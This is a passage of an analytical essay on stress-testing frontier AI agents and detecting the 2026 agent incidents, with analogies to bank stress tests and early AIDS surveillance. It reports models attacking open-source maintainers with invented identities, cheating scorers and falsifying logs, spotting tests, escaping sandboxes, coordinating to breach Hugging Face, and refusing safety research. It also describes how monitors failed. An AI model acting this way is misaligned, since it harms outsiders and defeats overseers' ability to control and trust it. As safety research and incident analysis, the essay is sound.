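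Some tests of frontier AI do have pass marks. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model under its Preparedness Framework. It later released the model with filters against cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote the threshold and judged the result itself. The Fed would have told a bank in a similar position how many percentage points of capital to add, but "critical" does not translate into a measurable amount of extra protection.

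A model may also get a good score by cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests had tried to cheat, by breaking the rules or taking a shortcut the task did not allow. The models did not reliably admit this when asked.

### Testing a model, a company or a whole sector

People use "stress test" for at least three activities, and they lead to different decisions.

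In a stress test, testers give a model a task and a set of tools and choose which safeguards to leave on. The test produces transcripts and a count of how often the model did something dangerous. The developer then decides whether to release the model, restrict it, train it further or strengthen the safeguards.

An incident drill tests how staff respond to an emergency. The organisers might tell the night staff that an agent has copied customers' files, then time how long the staff take to find someone who can cut off its access, restore the files and call the right regulator. If the call takes three hours because nobody has the number, the company fixes its contact list. With such a drill, OpenAI might not have had to report a breach to the Australian government through a general public inbox.

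Drills usually start with an alarm, so they can fail to test detection, the slowest part of a real incident. When AISI's security staff received an alert about one of its tests on 28 July 2026, they ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, which is fast by most standards. But the agents had started misbehaving three days earlier, on 25 July. Some drills should begin with the event itself and leave staff to discover it.

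A sector exercise presents many organisations with the same shock and compares their plans. Suppose ten hospitals use one AI model and each plans to switch to the same rival if it fails, but the rival can take on only three new hospitals at short notice. Each hospital could pass its own drill, but the sector exercise would show that the rival couldn't serve all ten. The health ministry could then pay for spare capacity or require some hospitals to keep enough staff to do the work by hand.

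### The test that reached a real person

AISI's July test was severe, though its purpose was to measure models' hacking skill. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its researchers were comparing two "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an agent must solve a problem such as finding a protected piece of data. They gave the task to seven models in 122 runs. To measure the models' full ability, they allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking.

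In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the test, and used invented identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

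Those figures are 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21 per cent) and 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3 per cent). They are poor estimates even for this test. The runs were not independent, because the actions came mainly from one long line of activity and later agents reused material that an earlier one had left online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. That explains only part of the behaviour, because agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had what they needed. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the open internet.

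The rates are even weaker evidence about ordinary use, where the filters are on and few people ask for help breaking into a network. The test did show that the behaviour was possible, and AISI had not anticipated its extent or severity. Few tests find something so far outside their purpose, and this one did partly because AISI had left the agents free to do things it had not planned for.

That freedom exposed a member of the public to an attack. A faulty bank stress test produces a wrong number, but the Fed's hypothetical recession does not make borrowers lose their houses. A test of an agent with internet access can cause the harm it is meant to measure, and the people at risk have not agreed to take part. AISI has since tightened its network controls and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a run.

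### Repeating the attack in a simulation

AISI then built a safer version. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios based on the recent incidents. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. In each scenario, the model faces a hard hacking challenge, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to be on by accident. A second AI model simulates the websites and people, so no real network is involved. The researchers ran each scenario five times, again with the cyber classifiers off.

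GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Some runs ended before the model could try this, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

The rates depended heavily on the wording of the task. In the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to attack in early trials, it completed the attack in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", this fell to 4 of 49. That one sentence prevented most of the attacks, but 8 per cent is still a lot for an agent that has just been told not to attack. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82 per cent of runs and always received an automatic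 reply telling it to use its best judgement. It treated this as approval in 44 per cent of runs. A person reading the request could have refused it, but many companies use agents so that nobody has to watch them.

AISI later gave the scenarios to eight models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, and examines the models' written reasoning to see what usually stopped them in the other runs.

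| Model | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

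GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have continued.

The researchers chose scenarios likely to provoke the behaviour, much as the Fed chooses a recession worse than the one it expects, so none of these percentages is the chance that a model will attack someone in ordinary use. The results are more useful for comparing models, or for checking whether a change in the instructions helps.

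Järviniemi and colleagues also resumed the July incident in a simulation and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When they asked it directly, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person. Even after they added a section to its notes telling it not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. Tests that rely only on a model's answers about what it would do are therefore weak evidence of how it will act in the middle of a long task.

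### Working back from an unacceptable outcome

The nearest AI equivalent of a reverse stress test is a safety case. AISI defined this in 2024 as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed starting the argument from an unacceptable outcome and showing why each route to it is blocked.

An AI agent in a hacking test might damage a stranger's software. It could reach that software through internet access that the testers allowed, through a mistake in the set-up, or through a person who copies the agent's code onto another machine. For each route, the developer has to name what blocks it and give evidence that the block works.

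A safety case for AISI's July test would have failed on the internet access that the test allowed. No technical control stopped an agent from using that access against outsiders, so the case would have rested on a belief that it wouldn't. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Writing a safety case would at least have forced someone to state the assumption, and a colleague might then have asked whether it still held for Mythos 5.

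Safety cases that argue a model is incapable of causing a harmful outcome can become outdated very quickly. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-5.6 Sol never did, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. AISI had turned off internet access this time, but Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a set-up error started both models further inside the network than AISI intended. The error harmed no one, but it shows why a safety case should treat set-up errors as a likely route to harm.

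Several barriers together can be weaker than they look if a single mistake can disable them all. If each of three barriers independently fails once in 100 attempts, all three fail together once in a million. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake that disables all three, the overall risk rises a thousandfold, to about 1 in 1,000. Capability tests are prone to this problem because testers often remove several protections at once. In July, AISI had turned off the filters and allowed internet access, and it had no live monitor built for the test.

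A safety case also covers only the routes to harm that are on its list. An independent reviewer can add some that the developer missed, and incidents elsewhere can reveal others, but no method guarantees a complete list.

### Stress tests for AI in finance

In 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests of the financial system. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) had already called for stress-testing protocols for AI systems and standard incident reports. The paper cites Tobias Adrian, a senior official at the International Monetary Fund, who suggested that AI-driven trading may have contributed to the sharp fall in Japanese and American shares on 5 August 2024. This is only a suggestion, and there is no public figure for how many trades AI systems make.

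Since capital covers losses from any cause, a single bank may not need a special test for AI. The case for one is stronger when many firms' software reacts to the same event. Suppose five funds use programs that sell once prices have fallen by 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 per cent respectively, and each sale lowers prices by another percentage point. A 2 per cent fall triggers no sales, but a 3 per cent fall triggers all five in turn, leaving prices 8 per cent lower. A supervisor who tested each program separately would find that it lowered prices by only one point.

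In a system-wide exercise like the Bank of England's, a supervisor could run firms' actual trading programs in a simulated market. This should be more reliable than asking managers to guess what the programs would do, but firms may change the software before the results are ready. Another exercise could test banks' backups by assuming that a model many of them use goes offline for three days.

Supervisors would also need real events to base their scenarios on. Gupta and colleagues propose a database to which regulators would report any AI-driven trade that moved a price by more than 5 per cent or volume by more than 20 per cent from its recent average. To protect firms' secrets, it would omit the times of the trades. Analysts might not need the times to count types of incident, but anyone investigating a chain of sales like the one above would mostly need to know the order of events. Gupta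 and colleagues tested the design on 2,999 artificial incidents, so the trial shows that analysts could use the format but not how common such events are.

### When the model recognises the test

Choosing different scenarios can reverse the result of a stress test. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's own testing, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. AISI found Astra far worse than Sol. Both results could be accurate for the situations tested, but a customer who saw only one would draw the wrong conclusion about the situations in the other test.

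The value of a test also depends on whether it was built before or after the training it is supposed to check. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify which tests it had built after training. The card now warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. A developer that trains a model on last month's incident and then tests it on something very similar has a problem like the one the Fed had with banks that bought contracts that would pay out in the stress test's hypothetical recession.

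Banks cannot change their past loans when the Fed starts its calculation, but an AI model may detect that it is being tested and act differently. This can distort the result in either direction. The model may attack more readily than it would in real life if it infers that its targets are simulated, or behave better than usual if it suspects that the testers are checking its conduct.

AISI found signs that models doubted the exercise was real and that they suspected it was a test of their conduct. In 89 per cent of runs, Astra's reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated, so part of its high score may reflect a belief that nobody could get hurt. Mythos 5 considered that the exercise might be a test of its conduct in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer Anthropic models, which scored 1 per cent or less, suspected this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to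 say whether those models are better behaved or just better at spotting the test.

Bad behaviour should still count when a model suspects it is in a simulation, as Järviniemi and colleagues recommend, because the model may be wrong. In the incidents during its own tests, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude was connected to the internet. Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model suspects a test. More realistic simulations should help. The AISI team let the model simulating the environment go back and correct its mistakes, but Astra still detected some errors and reported others that did not exist.

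Monitoring models during real work avoids part of the problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview, an earlier model, emerged only in monitored internal use, after a 24-hour review had cleared the model for that use. This is a reason to release a model in stages, starting with a few closely monitored users, though any early harm would then fall on them or on people nearby.

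Outsiders could also choose the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors set their own criteria, protect them from gaming, and reassess after a major release or a serious incident. An audit's conclusions would also expire when its assumptions no longer hold. This would suit a field in which AISI's hardest test became obsolete before the year ended, but the proposal would require many more skilled auditors and much deeper access to the companies.

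Basing tests on real incidents at least ensures that the scenarios are possible. It can also reveal behaviour that goes beyond the original event. In AISI's simulation, Astra used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and the researchers saw a broader range of misconduct than in the July incident. AISI considers past incidents valuable for designing tests, but it says that how to detect failures no earlier model has shown is an "urgent and open technical question", as Help Net Security reports.

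Stress tests can help reveal unanticipated risks if testers read the transcripts for anything odd as well as counting the behaviour they expected. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They confirmed no instances of sabotage, but noticed that two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, often refused to do the safety research at all. A score for sabotage alone would not have recorded these refusals, which would have reduced the amount of safety research done at a laboratory that relied on those assistants.

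## What found the AI agent incidents of 2026, and how late

The AI agent incidents of 2026 tested monitoring, log searches and outside reporting, and live monitoring did badly. In the seven incidents below, either the people affected noticed something odd first, or the developer found the evidence weeks or months later. Before the worst incident, the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI's monitors raised two alarms, but the company continued testing.

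### Who noticed, and when

| Incident | Date | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When others learned of the agents' role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models entered three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic, by searching its logs | July | End of July |
| OpenAI agents used the RubyGems software registry; researchers say they also tried to exploit it | May | The registry, which saw malicious files | By September | September, from researchers |
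| OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a message board | 11 May to 2 July | The wiki's moderator, on 2 June | Perhaps by 21 June | 4 September, from researchers |
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Apparently OpenAI, some weeks later | Around mid-August | 10 September, when OpenAI told the government |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 20 July | 20 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (public) |

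Developers seem to have found four of the seven incidents, counting Anthropic's breaches as three, by reviewing their own records. The affected organisations noticed the other three. Of those organisations, only Hugging Face recognised at the time that it was dealing with AI agents. The wiki's moderator saw spam, and RubyGems saw malicious uploads. Outside researchers did not connect either case to OpenAI until the end of the summer.

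The delays vary widely. Hugging Face, which has a security team, took a few days at most to find its incident. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach after 84 days, about a month after OpenAI did. The public learned about the wiki 116 days after the agents' first edits.

Other incidents are no more reassuring about live monitoring. The Anthropic model that filed incomplete visa applications kept filing them from May to August, so nothing stopped it after the first one. An Anthropic model also sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia, which went undetected for 72 days. Google's Gemini case, which involved a delay of nearly two months, is mainly an example of late disclosure.

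### The alarms before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the first came in May, when agents in training began leaving messages for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the service as a message board and noticed that some agents had reached the internet when they were not supposed to.

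On 27 June a security monitor raised an alarm about agents in a test of hacking skill. Staff traced the activity to the test and found the message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents overloaded the internal service and it crashed. After a second alarm on 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of the service. Staff shut it down, changed its settings and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the early hours of 8 July agents were back on the internet.

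The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems began on 11 July. Once agents could run commands on one of the company's machines, they gained administrative control over several groups of its computers in less than 13 hours.

OpenAI detected the problem but still failed to prevent the breach. Its monitors worked on 27 June, and its staff understood much of what they saw. The step from an odd event in a test to a decision by someone senior seems to have failed. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the message board's significance at the time. The FAA's staff made a similar mistake with their alerts near Washington. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

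Hugging Face caught the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort its security alerts. On 16 July it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack. The company had told the police, but did not know whose system it was or which model it ran on.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. On 19 July another alarm alerted OpenAI to agents attacking its internal systems. While investigating, staff found some Hugging Face passwords that the agents had collected, and they wrote to Hugging Face on 20 July to have them cancelled. Hugging Face had already cancelled passwords from the same collection because an attacker had used them, which is how OpenAI discovered that it was the attacker (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental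 attack*).

OpenAI learned what its agents had done nine days after the breach began and 23 days after the alarm of 27 June. It could well have taken longer if the agents had done less damage on OpenAI's own network, because the alarm that led to the discovery concerned a separate set of actions.

When Hugging Face investigated the attack, it wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. The commercial models it tried first refused, because their filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. People planning incident response would probably not think of this obstacle. The company switched to an open model running on its own computers and reconstructed the attack in hours. A hospital or a small software firm might not have had such a model ready.

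### The wiki that looked like a spam problem

The German wiki, DSEwiki, is a site for programmers that had been almost dormant for years. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* dates the first automated activity to 11 May. By mid-June, agents that seem to have been taking timed web-search tests were posting answers there for other agents to use. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported 18,000 messages under 3,700 different names.

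According to Willison's timeline, a human moderator started cleaning up on 2 June. At the height of the activity, the agents created about 400 pages a day and the moderator deleted about 100. The agents noticed the deletions and made backup copies.

The moderator saw the agents' work three months before the researchers published their account. But a person deleting spam from an old website has no reason to suspect an AI laboratory, and would not have known which one to contact. Although many of the accounts had names that hinted at OpenAI, anyone can choose such a name, and only researchers who were already looking for stray agents treated the names as evidence.

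Researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen found the site in late August and rebuilt its deleted pages from the edit history. They published on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day and said more transparency was needed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

OpenAI may have known about the incident for weeks without saying so. tbreak reports the researchers' finding that OpenAI's internet addresses visited the wiki on 21 June, and that the agents' edits stopped the next day apart from a brief return in early July. The obvious explanation is that someone at OpenAI noticed and switched the agents off, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the company then stayed quiet about the incident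 for weeks. OpenAI objected to the word "hacking", and told Reuters that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report about that breach. Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May* reports that OpenAI also denied a claim that its lawyers had discouraged staff from investigating.

If someone at OpenAI did stop the wiki activity on 22 June, then five days before the first security alarm the company had seen agents cooperating on a public website when they were supposed to work alone. Knowing this would have helped whoever advised on 27 June that the hacking test could continue, even if OpenAI is right that the two incidents had separate technical causes.

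After the researchers published, others looked for similar traces. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who linked likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, though much of it is unconfirmed. The volunteers were amateurs using search engines, and it took them a few days to find traces that had been public since spring.

### Incidents missing from the count

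The table contains only incidents that somebody found and disclosed, so it cannot show how often agents misbehave or what share of incidents each method catches. It is also more likely to include an agent's writing on a public wiki, which strangers can still read years later, than the copying of a file from a poorly guarded company network, which may leave no trace that anyone will ever look at. Log searches can add incidents only from companies that keep logs, search them and publish the results.

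Recent months will look safer than they were because incidents take time to come to light. If the delay is about 90 days, most incidents from November 2026 will not be public until February 2027. A fall in known incidents towards the end of the year would therefore be very weak evidence that fewer occurred.

Ecologists have a way of estimating how many fish are in a lake when they cannot catch them all, and a regulator could try it here. Suppose a developer's log search finds 20 incidents, outside researchers independently find 15, and three are on both lists. The researchers found 3 of the developer's 20, or 15 per cent. If they also found 15 per cent of all the incidents, the total is

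N = (20 × 15) / 3 = 100

The two lists together contain 32 different incidents, so about 68 would remain unknown. The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, but both would probably find the conspicuous cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. A low estimate would still be better than none, but nobody can make one for 2026 because it needs a full list from the developers as well as one from the volunteers.

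### What METR and Redwood could establish

OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face breach. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They describe the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

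OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the hacking test, each supposedly isolated from the others. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public.

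The agents divided up the work. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others persuaded agents with little time left to run experiments that might ruin their own scores but would help the group. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined it. Their written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was out of bounds and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

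The outsiders also corrected the accepted account of the motive. Hugging Face had studied the roughly 17,600 actions it could recover and concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test answers (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents were already sure their tasks had no legitimate answer and mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its computers, whereas the investigators could read the agents' reasoning before each step.

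OpenAI gave the team generous access by industry standards. The original plan was for two days on site with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI then invited the team back twice and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search, along with 1.2 million entries from the message board. Wijk and colleagues write that the return visits led them to expand and revise their report significantly, so a report based only on the original two days would have been less reliable.

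They took no fee, but OpenAI set limits on the work. It defined the period and agreed the list of questions, and it could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators say that, apart from the removals they mention, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. They could not run the research model themselves. Their remit excluded several questions that the public would most like answered:

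- how the behaviour arose in training
- whether the breach was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked

The German wiki shows the effect of the second exclusion. The report came out on 26 August, days before the four researchers' discovery became public, and the incident it described looked more isolated than it was.

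The team also had more evidence than it could read without help. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so AI agents did most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues caught them making errors and taking the side of the agents they were reading about. The team members noticed no deliberate deception by their AI readers, but say they might have missed it.

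Some agents had learned to falsify the record of their own actions to try to deceive the automatic scorer, and the two reports' accounts of this are hard to reconcile. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they had, about 7 per cent. The two statements may refer to different copies of the records, but neither team could resolve this before publication because the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report. The falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious experiments. But it matters whether agents can alter developers' records, because developers found more than half of the incidents in the table through them.

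### How one disclosure led to others

The disclosures led to further discoveries. After OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own test records and found its three breaches. OpenAI described its agents' message boards at a security conference on 5 August. The talk probably helped the four researchers who, later that month, were searching the web for places where agents might be leaving messages. Their report prompted volunteers to look for more sites, and led OpenAI to promise rules for disclosing misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

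None of these links depended on a regulator, and none was automatic. Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July did not lead OpenAI to suspect its own agents, even though staff had found them in control of an internal service 11 days earlier. A rule requiring developers to search their recent logs within a week of such a disclosure might have sped up discovery by a few days in July. It could not have helped with Anthropic's April incidents, because no earlier disclosure would have prompted a search.

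OpenAI and Hugging Face also changed their practices after the breach. Before it, OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning mainly in its staff's coding agents. It now also does this during training and testing, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This may be the most useful change, because it reverses the default that failed on 27 June, when activity continued unless staff had a reason to stop it. Hugging Face, which had been attacked over a weekend, now has serious alerts reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

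OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company designed the system after studying this incident, so catching it would be limited evidence of how well the system would detect behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

There is also a good deal of evidence that lessons did not last or came too late. OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July kept its agents off the internet for about two days. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the same service. Cleaning up after an incident therefore involves both stopping the agents and removing any material that later models could use.

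Other organisations also had repeat incidents. The UK AI Security Institute's agents began attacking outsiders during a test with internet access on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public warning. Anthropic's model was still filing visa applications in August. Trajectory Labs and the research institute Epoch AI reported further incidents as late as November.

Most of these repeats started before the new safeguards were in place, so they are poor evidence of whether the safeguards work, but better evidence of how quickly test managers responded. Managers kept running agents with roughly the old protections for days or weeks after hearing the news, even though an agent can take over a company's systems in half a day.

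### Faulty models or faulty tests?

People who have studied the breach disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the model and how much to the test. The evidence against the test is strong. According to Wijk and colleagues, the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Relative to its numbers, an unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up there than one that some model had solved:

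(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Time explains part of this, because an agent that cannot finish its task keeps working and has longer to stray from it. The test's setup seems partly responsible for that extra time, since OpenAI had allowed some agents far more effort than its customers can buy. It had also turned off the usual filters and let supposedly isolated agents share a service. OpenAI describes the outcome as an outlier caused by a rare combination of circumstances. In a later experiment, it found that agents' tendency to attack the test's infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products.

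Some early accounts went further and treated the agents as almost innocent. In late July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. The reasoning that Wijk and colleagues read a few weeks later rules this out for many of the agents. Those agents had been told they would fail if they used any method except the intended one, and the enormous effort they put into hiding what they had done from the scorer shows that they understood this. An impossible task explains why an agent would get stuck, but not why it would break into another company. A person given an impossible exam might cheat or hand in a blank page, but few would go that far, so it is fair to ask what in the model's training made the break-in seem a reasonable next step.

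OpenAI's analysis describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time directly, and the training process rewarded it for succeeding. OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. The more serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents also increased sharply. The research agents that set up the message board in July had trained during the weeks when an earlier message board was in use.

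If that account is right, the faulty model and the faulty test are partly the same problem, because a broken task in May taught the model something that it then did in July, in a test that also had broken tasks. The slow response in May would also be more serious. Staff saw agents using the message board that month and did not shut it down, which left a security hole open and kept the conditions under which the next model would learn to use it.

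The diagnosis still matters because it determines what gets fixed. If the test was at fault, the developer should remove the impossible tasks and cut the network connections, and the model may be safe to use elsewhere. If the model was at fault, it could behave the same way in any long and frustrating job, such as when a customer's agent cannot get into a supplier's database, and fixing the test only hides the problem. OpenAI addressed both possibilities by rebuilding its test environments and, on 25 July, stopping all use and training of the research model and the models derived from it. CyberScoop (2026) reports that the company regards the breach as much as an alignment failure (the model pursued something other than what its developer intended) as a security failure.

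The hundredfold reduction is encouraging, but it came from changing the agent's surroundings, not the model. OpenAI calls related experiments preliminary. Even a much lower rate can add up to many incidents in public use, as the estimate from Anthropic's test runs showed. GPT-5.6 Sol made up only about 5 per cent of the agents involved. It may be better behaved than the research model, or fewer copies of it may have found the message board.

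Cotra, one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the breach a major warning shot and possibly the last one we get. Her view goes well beyond what her team's report claims, but it would be hard to refute because the team's remit did not include how the behaviour arose. The Decoder reports that METR has asked for investigations that would trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and by then the developer may well be training the next model on many of the same tasks.

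## Failures that fit no existing category

In 2026, OpenAI's agents posted messages on a German wiki, and the moderator treated them as spam, the closest category available. Anyone who files reports under fixed headings has the same difficulty with an event that fits none of them. Such an event can still be discovered, but this depends on several conditions, and AI makes some of them less likely to be met.

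### Five conditions for detection

People can discover a new kind of failure through reports or monitoring if:

1. The effect is visible, meaning that it changes something a person or an instrument could notice.
2. Someone is in a position to see it.
3. That person has a reason to report it.
4. The form or log can record it, including details that nobody yet knows are important.
5. An analyst can connect the separate cases.

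None of these conditions requires anyone to know the cause, or even to have a name for the harm.

A known hazard that occurs at an unexpected rate, such as falls from a badly designed ladder, already has a category on the reporting form. If it goes undetected, the reason is more likely to be that each fall looks too ordinary to report, or that the analyst doesn't know how many ladders are in use. The ASR hip implant had both problems until a registry counted every operation.

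When a familiar harm has an unfamiliar cause, people usually notice and report the harm, but the form may not record the cause. If a fire report offers only "electrical", "cooking", "smoking" and "other", the investigator has nowhere to write that a glass paperweight on a sunny windowsill started the fire. An analyst with twenty such fires under "other" cannot tell that they share a cause.

A harm that nobody has named can fail three of the conditions. For example, someone who loses sleep worrying about a wristband's sleep score may not think to report it, the reporting form has no category for it, and the analyst doesn't know to look for it. But the wearer may still return the wristband or ask a doctor for sleeping pills, and a shop or pharmacy will record that for its own purposes. In 1981, such records helped to reveal AIDS.

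### Requests for a rare drug

Sandy Ford, a drug technician at the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC), handled doctors' requests for drugs that were otherwise unavailable in the United States. One was pentamidine, which treats a rare pneumonia caused by *Pneumocystis*. According to *In Memoriam* (2016), an obituary in a CDC journal, she noticed in early 1981 that requests for it were increasing and that the patients were adult men, whereas most earlier patients had been children. One New York doctor asked for a second course of the drug because the first had not worked, which had never happened before. Two weeks later, another told her about five men who had both the pneumonia and Kaposi sarcoma, a rare cancer. Ford informed her supervisor.

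Doctors' observations, as well as the drug records, led to the discovery. On 5 June 1981 CDC published a report of five cases in Los Angeles. *AIDS*, a history of CDC's response by Curran and Jaffe, credits the report to alert doctors there and a CDC officer who worked with them. In a later CDC interview, Jaffe recalled that he and his colleagues then asked the drug service to search its past requests for patients with no obvious reason for a weakened immune system. The service found a few in the same records that had given Ford an early warning, and these patients showed that the Los Angeles cases were not isolated.

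Ford's discovery depended on a stable baseline. An earlier review of pentamidine requests had found that almost all American patients with this pneumonia had cancer or another known cause of a weakened immune system, so a few otherwise healthy men stood out without any statistical test. The discovery also depended on Ford's alertness. She had no formal medical training, but she dealt with the doctors herself, kept careful records and knew what a normal request looked like.

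The records also existed for a purpose other than detecting new diseases. CDC was the only source of pentamidine, so doctors who wanted it for a very sick patient had a strong reason to contact the agency even if they had never thought of a new disease. If ordinary pharmacies had stocked the drug, the same doctors could have treated the same patients without any one person seeing the pattern.

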